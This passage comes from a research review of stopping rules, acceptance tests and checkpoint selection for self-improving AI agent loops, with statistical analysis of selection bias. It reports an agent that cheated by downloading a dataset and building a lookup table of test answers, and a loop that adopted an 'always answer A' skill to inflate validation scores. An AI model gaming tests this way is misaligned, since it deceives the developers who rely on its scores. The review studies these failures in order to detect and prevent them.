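|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% | −1.10 to +1.96 |
| GSM8K | 200 | round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% | −1.91 to +0.31 |
| OfficeQA | 24 | round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% | −8.72 to +6.39 |

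The clearest result is on SearchQA, where stopping early saved more than 90% of the tokens with no sign of a loss. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with early stopping was also slightly lower for two other language models, by 1.6 and 1.2 points. Each interval includes zero, but three losses out of three suggest that early stopping lowers accuracy by about a point there. The OfficeQA interval is too wide to show that stopping was harmless. The full run had raised accuracy by 19 points, and the data are consistent with early stopping having lost almost half of that gain.

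On SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the procedure raised no alarm. That is the right outcome, but with few questions the procedure can also stay silent when it should stop. If no answers change at all, it needs about

log(1/δ) / (*n* · log(1 + λε))

rounds to raise an alarm. At the maximum bet of 0.5, that is 3 rounds with 200 questions and 25 rounds with 24 questions. OfficeQA's run had only 16 rounds, so a pure standstill could never have set off an alarm. The alarm in round 8 must have come from proposals that broke more answers than they repaired.

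The results on LiveMath, which had 18 validation questions, show both the value of stopping and the limits of the method. In round 16, SkillOpt accepted a skill that instructed the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Validation accuracy jumped because "A" was so often the right answer. The procedure had signalled a stop in round 8 and returned the state from round 1, so a developer who followed it would have avoided the bad skill. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it stopped because progress had ended long before, not because it detected the trick. Had SkillOpt found the same trick in round 3, the procedure would have counted it as a large improvement and become less likely to stop.

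The settings affected the timing of the alarm more than the returned state. Across 15 combinations of ε and δ on SearchQA, the alarm came anywhere from round 3 to round 10, but the estimated change point was always round 2. Halving the validation set to 100 questions moved that change point to round 4.

### The independence assumption

The guarantee assumes that, given everything known before a reading, the outcomes on different questions are independent. The proof uses this to replace the expected value of a product with a product of expected values, which is at most 1 if the average expected gain is at least ε. Independence is doubtful when the loop rereads a fixed set of questions. If ten of them depend on parsing dates correctly, one new instruction may fix all ten or break all ten, and the loop tests the same ten again in every round.

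A defender of the proof could reply that a proposal's effect on each question is fixed once the loop writes the proposal. Only random variation in the model's answers would then remain, and that may well be independent from question to question. The proof would then hold, but a false alarm would require every proposal to have an expected gain of at least ε, which is a much stricter condition. Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions suggest that few loops meet it.

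A search with mixed proposals can therefore set off an alarm while it is still worth running. Suppose half the proposals repair 20 answers out of 200, and the other half break 10. The average gain is 2.5 points, well above an ε of one point. But with the three fixed bets, a process that starts in a round whose proposal breaks answers reaches a wealth of about 25 in that round alone. The average wait for an alarm is then 2 rounds, far below the guaranteed 20.

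Reusing the questions can also delay an alarm. If proposals increasingly suit those particular questions, the procedure counts the gains as real progress and continues the run.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that outcomes are independent even with a reused pool, provided that the loop fixes the candidate before drawing questions at random with replacement. The result covers accuracy on that pool but doesn't guarantee accuracy on new questions. Yin and colleagues' loop reads every question in every round, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Their stopping rule is best treated as a practical method with encouraging results, and its 20-round guarantee as a rough guide.

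### Testing each change before accepting it

Developers can also use a betting test earlier in the loop, to keep bad changes out. *PACE* replaces the usual greedy rule, which accepts any higher score, with a test of whether the candidate is really better. It compares the candidate with the current version one question at a time and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. The test's wealth starts at 1, grows by half when only the candidate is right, and halves when only the current version is right. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the questions run out first, it keeps the current version.

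Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. A candidate that wins 5 questions and loses 3 ends with a wealth of 0.95, and the loop rejects it even though it scored higher. At this bet size, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ, so small but real improvements often fail the test.

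The experiments in *PACE* tested small Qwen language models, using 40 questions to decide whether to accept each change and 120 fresh questions to check those decisions. An accepted change, or commit, was false if it didn't raise accuracy on the fresh questions. In one experiment the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a known improvement. The greedy rule made 3 to 3.4 commits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE made only the one correct commit. For the larger model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy rule, but the greedy result varied so much between five runs that the difference may be due to chance. When the harmful sentence was milder and removing it was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14.

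The contrast was greater when no real improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 commits per run, 72% to 100% of them false, while PACE averaged at most 0.3. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit comes from requiring some evidence before a commit. The betting test can also stop early, which saved about 18% of the evaluations.

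The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each candidate separately. A run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average, and would then almost certainly accept at least one. The guarantee also doesn't cover how earlier results on the same questions shape later candidates.

### Limits for a whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. They divide a total error budget δ among the tests, for example by giving test number *k* a share of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so that the shares never add up to more than δ. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also counts changes against a fixed error budget. Under such a budget, later tests become very strict. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a candidate that wins 55% of up to 512 comparisons has a 29% chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but less than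 a 5% chance if it is the tenth to be tested. No test that strict could accept this candidate more than 15% of the time.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared these rules over 30 rounds in six settings, using three benchmarks with each of two language models. One version of Wu and colleagues' method accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all runs. PACE made no false commits in five of the six settings, while an average of 46% of the changes accepted by the greedy rule were false. The greedy rule still ended with a higher score than PACE in four settings, and its average gain was slightly larger (23.6 points against 22.4), because its false commits did less damage than PACE did by rejecting good changes.

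Gao, Qi and Cui propose a compromise that limits the share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful. It had the highest average gain, 24.8 points, with less than 3% false commits. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result, because with the settings they used it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on an allowance for reused questions, and they have no method for estimating the right allowance from data.

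A developer with a separate audit set may be able to tolerate occasional false commits, because they can undo the damage after a later audit. A strict test is more useful when changes are hard to reverse or when audits take too many resources to run often.

### Which checkpoint to return

The usual rule is to restore the checkpoint with the highest reading. In the sequence of 12 readings, that is checkpoint 9, with a reading of 72 and a true quality of 69. This rule needs no extra settings and works well when readings are precise, or when the peak is so flat that choosing the wrong checkpoint makes little difference to quality.

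Alternatively, developers can return the earliest checkpoint whose reading is within noise of the highest. The relevant noise is that of the difference between two checkpoints on the same questions. Yin and colleagues calculate its standard error as

√((*q* − *d*²)/*n*),

where *d* is the difference in accuracy and *q* the share of questions that only one of the two gets right. Suppose the audit set has 500 questions. Checkpoint 9 alone is right on 15 of them, and checkpoint 7 alone on 10. Then *d* is 0.01, *q* is 0.05 and the standard error is one point. Their readings differ by exactly one point, so the rule returns checkpoint 7, with a true quality of 70.

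Choosing the earlier of two similar checkpoints makes most sense when the search score may be diverging from quality, since the earlier one has had less optimisation against that score. It makes less sense with a small audit set, because the standard error on 24 questions can approach 10 points and the rule may then select a checkpoint from near the start of the run. In a run with reversion, going further back also discards more work.

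The third option, Yin and colleagues' estimated change point, depends heavily on ε. For small bets, and if the loop keeps every proposal, it returns approximately the state with the highest value of

accuracy − ε · (number of rounds so far).

With ε set to one point per reading, this formula picks checkpoint 7 from the 12 readings. With ε at two points per reading, it picks checkpoint 2, which has a true quality of only 63. A higher ε saves computing time when it stops training earlier, but here all the checkpoints are already trained, so it saves no time and only changes which one the developers get.

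Most loops reject some proposals, which can lead the procedure to restore too early a checkpoint. Suppose five proposals change accuracy by +5, −3, −3, +2 and −3 points, and the loop accepts only the two gains. With ε at one point, the evidence that proposals are no longer worthwhile is strongest when counted from round 2, so the procedure returns the state after round 1. It loses the 2-point gain from round 4 because of failures in rounds 2 and 3 that the loop had already rejected. The change point estimates when proposals stopped being worthwhile, and the best checkpoint may come later. Developers can use the alarm to end the run, then choose among the saved states by evaluating them on a separate audit set.

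## Experiments that compare audited with unchecked search

A clean test of auditing would apply all four policies to the same search, then grade the checkpoints they return on data that none of them had used. Yin and colleagues came close when they compared early stopping with full runs. Most other experiments change several parts of the system at once, or grade a choice on the same scores used to make it. They still give a rough idea of how much choosing a better checkpoint can add, and how much of the gain comes from something else.

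### What a perfect final choice would add

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many medals AI agents lose by submitting the wrong checkpoint. The agents wrote machine-learning code for 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Each run had one GPU and 24 hours, and it won a medal if its final submission would have placed high enough on the competition's leaderboard. Each script computed its own search score by five-fold cross-validation. It trained on four-fifths of the labelled data, scored itself on the remaining fifth, repeated this with each of the other fifths held out, and averaged the five scores. In unchecked search, the agent submitted the script with the highest average at the end of the run.

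The researchers then asked what would have happened if the agents had known the test scores, either only when making the final choice or throughout the search.

| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the submission | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | – |
| Validation | Test | 9 to 11.6 points |
| Test | Test | 9.4 to 16.6 points |

The middle row shows end selection, with the test set used as the audit set. Toledo and colleagues report the gain from this selection as 9 to 13 points in their introduction and 9 to 11.6 points in their detailed results. Both ranges are large compared with their best agent's results, which won medals in 47.7% of its runs.

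The range in the last row depends on how the agents searched. Two of them sometimes built on scripts other than the current best, and knowing the test scores throughout would have gained them 9.4 and 12.4 points. A perfect final choice recovered essentially all of that. The other two always built on the script with the highest score, and they lost 15 and 16.6 points by relying on validation scores. For them a perfect final choice recovered only a little over 60%, probably because misleading scores had also led to worse edits later in the search, so the better scripts were never written and couldn't be selected at the end.

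All of these gains are upper bounds on the gains from a real audit set. The experiments used the same test scores to select and grade each submission, so no other way of choosing among the same scripts could have won more medals. A real audit set would contain different examples, and the script that scored best on them would sometimes miss a medal that another script would have won.

Some of the gain is also luck. Suppose a run produces 50 scripts of identical quality, all slightly too weak for a medal, and each has a 5% chance of earning one through a lucky test score. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one earns a medal is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Choosing by test score would then raise the medal rate from 5% to 92%, even though no script is better than the others. Scripts from a single search tend to make the same mistakes on the same examples, so the real overestimate is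 much smaller, but there is no way to measure it from this experiment.

When Toledo and colleagues submitted the three scripts with the highest validation scores and counted only the best result, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. This result has the same bias, since the best script is again chosen by its test score, but it suggests that the scripts worth submitting are usually near the top of the validation ranking. A developer could therefore use the search score to make a shortlist and score only those scripts on the audit set. Comparing fewer scripts there makes it less likely that one is selected because of a lucky score.

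Checking matters more as runs get longer. When the researchers extended the time limit to 90 hours, one agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. Another agent's rate peaked at about 53%, 6 points above the best result at 24 hours, and then also declined. Both agents' validation scores kept rising, so the agents could see no reason to stop.

### Consistent outside scoring

Much of the same team later built AIRA2, the competition system whose agents never see the audit scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed it partly to find out whether agents in long runs really overfit their data or whether unreliable scoring misleads them.

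A coordinating program randomly splits the labelled data once. Agents train their models on 80% of the data, another 10% produces the search score, and the last 10% is the audit set. The agents do not have the labels for the last two parts. When an agent finishes a script, the coordinator runs it in a separate environment, computes the search score with its own code and returns only that score. The system uses end selection, submitting the script with the best audit score when the search ends. The held-out 20% is lost to training, because the system never retrains the chosen model on it.

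For comparison, the researchers removed the whole protocol and let agents score their own work on whatever splits they chose, as in the earlier study. The table shows the average percentile rank over 30 competitions, where 100 is first place on the leaderboard.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

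Removing the protocol lowered the system's rank at 24 hours to 56.8, as did cutting it from eight GPUs to one. In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the protocol with gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, slightly less than the differences in the table. They take the smaller figures from a shaded region of a graph, which may start from a slightly different curve. The discrepancy matters little because each average has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.3 points, so a gap of 13 to 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

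The plateau after 24 hours is weaker evidence. Between 24 and 72 hours, the rank fell by 0.5 points without the protocol and rose by 4.2 with it. This 4.7-point difference is about as large as the standard error of a single average, though comparing the same runs at two times removes some of the noise.

The gap at 3 hours is harder to explain by overfitting. The protocol already made a difference of 16.5 points, though the agents had had little time to adapt to any particular set of examples. This suggests scoring problems from the start of the run, such as lucky splits and bugs like the one that produced a perfect log-loss.

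Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested the effect of the audit set separately from the rest of the protocol. They kept the consistent outside scoring but chose the final script by its search score instead of its audit score. Scripts chosen this way kept improving on the test as the run went on, whereas they would have got worse if the agents had been overfitting the search data. Choosing by audit score made only a marginal difference. Even a perfect choice, based on the test scores, would have added only about 4 percentile points.

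Most of the protocol's gain therefore came from consistent outside scoring and very little from the separate audit set. Removing the protocol gave the agents back the answers, the choice of splits and the scoring code all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A team whose agents grade their own work should probably fix that before it sets aside 10% of its data for an audit set. The audit set could matter more in longer runs, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

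Neither safeguard works if the agents can find the answers elsewhere. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, the system beat the best published result on 11. The researchers read the code for all 11 and found problems in 5. For a set of questions about company finances, an agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0 on the test, where the best published result was 0.78. Because the agent had the answers to the final test set, the researchers could discover the cheating only by reading the code.

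### Choosing the best iteration or steering the loop

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) compared two remedies for an optimization loop whose performance gets worse as it runs. A language model read clinical notes and decided whether each one recorded a given symptom. Other agents explained its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, starting from only the symptom's name. The loop ran for seven iterations on 200 development notes, and the researchers graded the results on another 200.

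They tried two ways to stabilise the loop. A selector let all seven iterations finish and then returned the one with the best score on the development notes. A guiding agent acted during the run, instructing the loop to change direction whenever an iteration failed to improve on the one before.

The table shows the F1 score on the 200 grading notes. F1 combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows the iteration that scored best on those notes.

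| Symptom | Share of notes | Last iteration | Selector | Guiding agent | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The selector beat the last iteration on all three symptoms. It beat the guiding agent on two and tied on the third. It returned the first iteration each time, so the other six rounds of rewriting contributed nothing to the final result.

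These results are good evidence against returning the last state by default, but they provide little evidence about audit sets, because Cagan and colleagues didn't use one. Their selector used the development score, which had guided the loop from the start. In effect, they compared two forms of unchecked search, one that returns the last state and one that returns the highest-scoring state.

Cagan and colleagues' loop wrote its prompts in response to errors on the development notes and went back to the previous prompt whenever the development F1 fell. The selector then used the same measure on the same notes. The loop therefore had information about how the selector would judge its prompts, although Cagan and colleagues suggest that selection works better because the loop lacks this information. It would have lacked it if the selector had used a separate audit set.

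The comparison with steering is also not entirely direct. The figures for the guiding agent are the best that the steered runs achieved, so both columns involve some choice among iterations, but from different sets of candidates. For brain fog, the steered run reached the highest development F1 in the study, 0.47, but found none of the true cases in the grading notes. Steering gave the loop more opportunities to fit the development notes, and a separate audit set might have exposed this before anyone relied on the result.

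Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that steering made the swings in performance more extreme. The paper itself reports that steering reduced the swings on the development notes but made overfitting worse. The summary's advice not to steer an unstable process is too broad, given this mixed result and an experiment with only one guiding agent, one language model and three symptoms.

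The brain fog results also depend on very few patients. A list of keywords that flagged every note had an F1 of 0.058, which is what it would score with exactly 6 true cases among 200 notes. A model that finds one of those cases and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.25, and finding a second case raises it to 0.44. The gap between the selector's choice and the best iteration in hindsight could therefore be due to a single patient. Having so few cases also made accuracy useless as a warning, because at its worst the loop missed every case and was still right on at least 95% of the notes.

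*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also compared the last attempt with the best one. Four AI agents each worked on six benchmarks, designing training data for the same 35-billion-parameter model. They trained the model, studied the feedback and revised the data. In 14 of the 24 agent-benchmark pairs, a later attempt beat the agent's first valid one. Of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower score and the rest matched their best.

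The 78% figure is weak evidence that agents spoil their own work, because nearly all searches would end below their best score even if every attempt were equally good and the scores varied only by chance. The result does support saving every checkpoint, which takes few resources. Meng and colleagues let the agents choose among their checkpoints using the same feedback that had guided the revisions, so their method is also unchecked search that returns the highest-scoring state.

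### A held-out gate on every rewrite

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) tested RSEA, a loop that rewrites a language model's instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. The instructions have three parts: a general strategy, a list of reusable skills and a collection of step-by-step procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts some practice tasks, rewrites all three parts based on the results, and then attempts a separate set of held-out validation tasks.

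The loop continues from the new instructions if their validation score is at least as high as that of the current ones, and otherwise keeps the current ones. It also records the best instructions so far and replaces them only when a new version scores strictly higher. The record starts with empty instructions, so the loop returns the original agent if no rewrite improves on it.

This is reversion with a validation check after every step. The agent writes its new instructions from the practice tasks alone, but the validation tasks also serve as search data because they are used to evaluate every proposal.

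Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with the original agent and with several other methods that add instructions to a fixed model. The table shows two of these methods that have no held-out check. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a page of notes as it works through the tasks, and Agent Workflow Memory collects procedures from successful attempts. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop, and WebShop scores purchases in a simulated online store from 0 to 1.

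| Method | Held-out gate | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| RSEA | yes | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | no | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | no | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise the WebShop results, where Dynamic Cheatsheet lost more than two-thirds of the original agent's score. RSEA avoided this loss because its gate rejected every rewrite and returned empty instructions, which left the agent identical to the original. The difference between their scores of 0.437 and 0.429 is therefore noise.

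But the two methods differ in much more than the gate. Dynamic Cheatsheet also uses a different kind of notes, rewrites them differently, and changes them during the test itself. Agent Workflow Memory has no gate either, yet it had the highest scores in the table on both τ-bench and WebShop, which also counts against a simple explanation based on the gate. Going without a gate seems to make results less predictable, and they can be better as well as worse.

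The researchers removed the gate from RSEA itself only on ALFWorld. This version chose its instructions by their score on the practice tasks, where it reached 100%, and then scored 66.7% on the test. With the gate, RSEA scored 67.3%, and the original agent scored 63.6%. The paper describes the fall from 100% to 66.7% as severe overfitting. The practice score was no longer a useful estimate of quality, but removing the gate lowered the test score by only 0.6 percentage points. If the test had 162 episodes, as in a neighbouring experiment, that difference is one episode.

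The gate guarantees that RSEA does at least as well as the original agent on the validation tasks, but not on new ones. On τ-bench, the validation success rate rose from 20% to 36% as the loop ran, but on the 60 test tasks RSEA succeeded on 24 and the original agent on 25. Selection bias would produce this pattern, although 60 tasks are too few to rule out a modest real improvement.

RSEA's best evidence for the gate is the set of rewrites it rejected on WebShop. Each scored below the original agent on the validation tasks, and a loop without a gate would have used one of them. The resulting drop in test score is unknown. A gate like this is probably most valuable as a safeguard when the starting agent is already good and most changes are likely to harm it.

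### Held-out readings that never return to the agent

Researchers can also monitor an unchecked search without stopping or changing it. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Search to Research* with agents that look for stock-market signals. In each of 50 tasks, an agent had to turn an idea from a financial research report into a factor, a formula that ranks shares by expected return. The agent could test and revise the factor for ten iterations using Chinese market data from 2013 to June 2024.

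After every iteration, the researchers froze the agent's current factor and scored it on data from July 2024 to July 2026. The agents never saw these scores, so each score is a fair measurement of its checkpoint, no matter how many checkpoints were scored before it. The score combines the factor's return relative to its risk, how consistently it ranks shares, and how faithful it is to the original idea. The table shows results for four of the nine language models, averaged over five runs of all the tasks.

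| Model | 3 iterations | 6 iterations | 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.4 | 73.5 | 83.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

All nine models did better at ten iterations than at three, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse at ten than at six, by less than a tenth of a point. An audit that used these averages to choose between stopping at 3, 6 or 10 iterations would therefore have gained very little over always running ten. Ten iterations are few compared with more than eleven years of market data, so the agents had limited opportunity to overfit. Averages can also hide tasks on which an earlier factor was better, and choosing among the factors at the end of the search might have helped on those tasks.

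For Claude Opus 5, stopping early at iteration 6 would have cut the cost per task by 41% but lowered the score by 4.8 points.

Faithfulness to the original idea, one part of the score, fell for seven of the nine models between iterations 6 and 10. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 4.04 to 3.70 out of 5. The overall score still rose because the factors earned more for the risk they took. A developer who cared mainly about testing the original idea might have preferred the factors from iteration 6. The best checkpoint therefore depends on how the audit weights the parts of the score, even when the measurements are sound.

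Shin's study of growth forecasts has a similar design, with held-out data that arrived after the search. All three searches ran unchecked. The two final scripts that still performed well on the later data also beat every conventional method in the comparison. The best conventional method had an error 0.974 times that of the simple average.

Shin also scored two intermediate scripts from each search, so we can see what end selection would have done. The figures are forecast errors relative to the simple average on the 2017–2025 data, so lower is better.

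| Search | Intermediate scripts | Final script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 and 1.004 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.980 and 0.990 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 1.005 and 1.020 | 1.089 |

In the first two searches, the final script was the best of the three, and stopping at either of the earlier ones would have lost most of the gain. Most of the second search's success came from adding a correction for the most recent forecast error, which improved the ratio from 0.990 to 0.811. In the third search, a last round of changes improved the search score but made the later forecasts worse. End selection would have recovered a script with a ratio of 1.005, about as good as the simple average. Excluding the pandemic quarters of 2020 does not change which script is best in any of the searches.

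These comparisons use the later data both to choose a script and to grade it, so the gain in the third search is an upper bound, as in the experiment with test scores. Shin picked the intermediate scripts to represent different phases of each search, and a full set of checkpoints might have included better scripts.

The success of the two surviving scripts is also uncertain. One-sided tests of whether they forecast better than the simple average gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.13, and with only 36 quarters such tests have little power to detect a difference. Shin adds that the language model behind the agent may have learned about the later period during training. Keeping data out of the agent's workspace wouldn't prevent this, and the same concern applies to recent market data.

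### Gains and confounding differences

AIRA2's comparison between the search split and the unseen split is the only one in the table below that kept the search the same and tested the choice made with a separate audit set on untouched data. The gain was marginal. The larger gains in the table come from better scoring, from not returning the last state by default, or from grading choices on the same scores used to make them.

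| Study | What was compared | Gain | What else differed, or limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | Unchecked search and end selection by test score | 9 to 13 points in medal rate | Same searches, but the test scores both made and graded the choice |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Self-scored search and the full protocol with end selection | 15.0 percentile points at 24 hours, 19.7 at 72 | Hidden answers, fixed splits and outside scoring code |
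| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Final choice on the search split and on the unseen split | Marginal | Nothing |
| Cagan and colleagues | Last iteration and the one with the best search score | 0.12 to 0.34 in F1 | Same searches, but no audit set and very few positive cases for one symptom |
| Cagan and colleagues | Steering the loop and choosing afterwards | 0 to 0.25 in F1 | Steering produced different candidates |
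| Meng and colleagues | Last attempt and best attempt | Best attempt higher in 78% of searches that continued past it | The best attempt cannot be lower, by definition |
| Nguyen and colleagues | RSEA without and with its gate, on ALFWorld | 0.6 points | The version without a gate selected on its practice tasks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Dynamic Cheatsheet and RSEA, on WebShop | 0.30 in score | Different notes, rewriting method and schedule |
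| Deng and colleagues | Three and ten iterations of unchecked search | Higher held-out score for all nine models | No audited search for comparison |
| Shin | Final script and the best of three on later data | Error ratio cut from 1.089 to 1.005 in one search, no change in two | The later data both made and graded the choice |

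## How repeated readings of the same data mislead

When Toledo and colleagues used test scores both to choose and to grade scripts, the medal gains they found were upper bounds. How much such gains are overstated depends on the number of readings, the size of the audit set and how much the search learns from each reading. The calculations below use an audit set of 1,000 questions, read once for each of 20 checkpoints. A checkpoint's true accuracy is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of questions from the same source.

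### The best of 20 noisy readings

Suppose that all 20 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 80% and that their errors are unrelated. The standard error of each reading is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 1000), or 1.26 points. The highest of 20 such readings lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the best reading will be about 82.4%, although no checkpoint is better than 80%. In general, for *K* equally good checkpoints with accuracy *p*,

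selection bias = κ · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where κ is the expected maximum of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Readings (*K*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Selection bias, in points | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few readings. Going from 20 readings to 1,000 adds less than 2 points. Hu and Tang point out that √(2 ln *K*), which textbooks often use to approximate κ, is accurate only for large *K*. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

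### Why similar checkpoints give less bias

Checkpoints from one run usually share most of their code or weights, and they get many of the same questions wrong. Hu and Tang therefore split the error of a reading into a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual part causes selection bias. The shared part comes from questions that are unusually easy or hard for every candidate, so it moves all the readings together and can't favor any one candidate.

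For equally accurate checkpoints, the individual part has a standard error of √(*q*/(2*n*)), where *q* is the share of questions that only one of two checkpoints gets right. Unrelated checkpoints with 80% accuracy differ in this way on 32% of questions, which gives the earlier 1.26 points. If they differ on only 5%, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the selection bias falls from 2.4 to 0.9 points. The shared error can still make all 20 readings too high or too low, but it averages to zero over many possible audit sets.

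A rule that accepts only measured improvements biases the recorded gain upward, even with a single candidate. A candidate that is worse than the current version by one standard error of the measured difference still has a 16% chance of appearing better. When it does, noise has raised its measured gain by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so the loop records an improvement of about half a standard error.

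Hu and Tang tested a model with all these effects on loops that choose among four rewrites of an instruction, using only changes accepted in the first round, before any selection questions were reused. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The actual and predicted overstatements were 3.2 and 3.8 points with 64 questions, and 0.1 and 1.3 points with 256. Although the averages at 16 questions match closely, the model made large errors in individual settings. In one, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points when the actual figure was 12.9.

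### When an inflated reading still picks a good checkpoint

Equally good checkpoints produce the most selection bias, but then it makes no difference which one the developers choose. If true accuracy varies between checkpoints, a high reading reflects both luck and quality. Let *s* be the standard deviation of true accuracy and *e* the individual error of a reading. If both are normally distributed, the checkpoint with the highest reading is on average better than a typical checkpoint by

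κ · *s*²/√(*s*² + *e*²),

and its reading is too high by

κ · *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²).

With 20 checkpoints and an individual error of 1.26 points, this gives:

| Spread of true accuracy (*s*) | Real advantage over a typical checkpoint | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 2.4 points |
| 1.26 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 points | 5.2 points | 0.9 points |

Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, show the same pattern. The bias was largest in small, noisy samples with near-ties and shrank as the leader's advantage grew. With a clear winner, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, while aggressive corrections for near-ties could make the estimate too low. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) adds up the bias as the data arrive and reaches a similar conclusion. Most of the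 bias builds up while several models are close to the lead. Once one model is well ahead, further questions add almost none, because luck on them no longer decides the winner.

A wrong choice also loses little accuracy when two checkpoints are nearly tied. Suppose two checkpoints differ on 5% of the 1,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.7 points. If one is truly better by 2 points, the readings will almost never reverse the order. If it is better by half a point, they will reverse it about a quarter of the time, but each mistake loses only half a point. Whatever the true difference, the expected loss is never more than about 0.12 points.

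The bias does more harm when developers use the winning score for more than choosing a checkpoint. Suppose they compare two training recipes by their best scores. If one recipe has 20 unrelated checkpoints and the other has 2, the first starts with an advantage of more than a point and a half. An inflated score can also lead a team to release a model that hasn't improved.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the first and latest instruction of each loop on 64 questions not used in selection. This cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7 and took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so 64 questions are too few to measure an improvement of a few points.

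### A limit for end selection

The average bias doesn't tell developers how wrong an unlucky set of readings could be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a limit for one checkpoint chosen without using the audit data. The chance that its reading differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2*n*ε²).

With *K* checkpoints, the chance that at least one reading is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is *K* times as large. This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

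ε = √(ln(2*K*/δ)/(2*n*)).

With δ = 0.05, a single reading is within 4.3 points of the truth with at least 95% probability. For 20 readings, the limit that holds for all of them at once is 5.8 points. The increase is only 1.5 points because *K* appears inside a logarithm.

If every reading is within ε of the true value, the checkpoint with the highest reading is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The gap reaches 2ε when the best checkpoint's reading is too low by ε and the selected checkpoint's is too high by ε. Here 2ε is 11.6 points, so the guarantee is much weaker than the average results above.

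The limit is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the checkpoints' accuracy. It allows for as much noise as fair coin tosses would produce, but answers that are right 80% of the time vary less. A normal approximation that uses the 80% figure reduces the limit from 5.8 points to about 3.8. The union bound also makes the limit loose because it adds the 20 chances of error as if no two could occur together, while similar checkpoints often have misleading readings at the same time.

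End selection and early stopping within a single run both meet the condition that the audit data are not used to produce the checkpoints. If a run is stopped after eight readings because of the audit results, the limit still holds, because it already covers all 20 checkpoints the full run would have produced.

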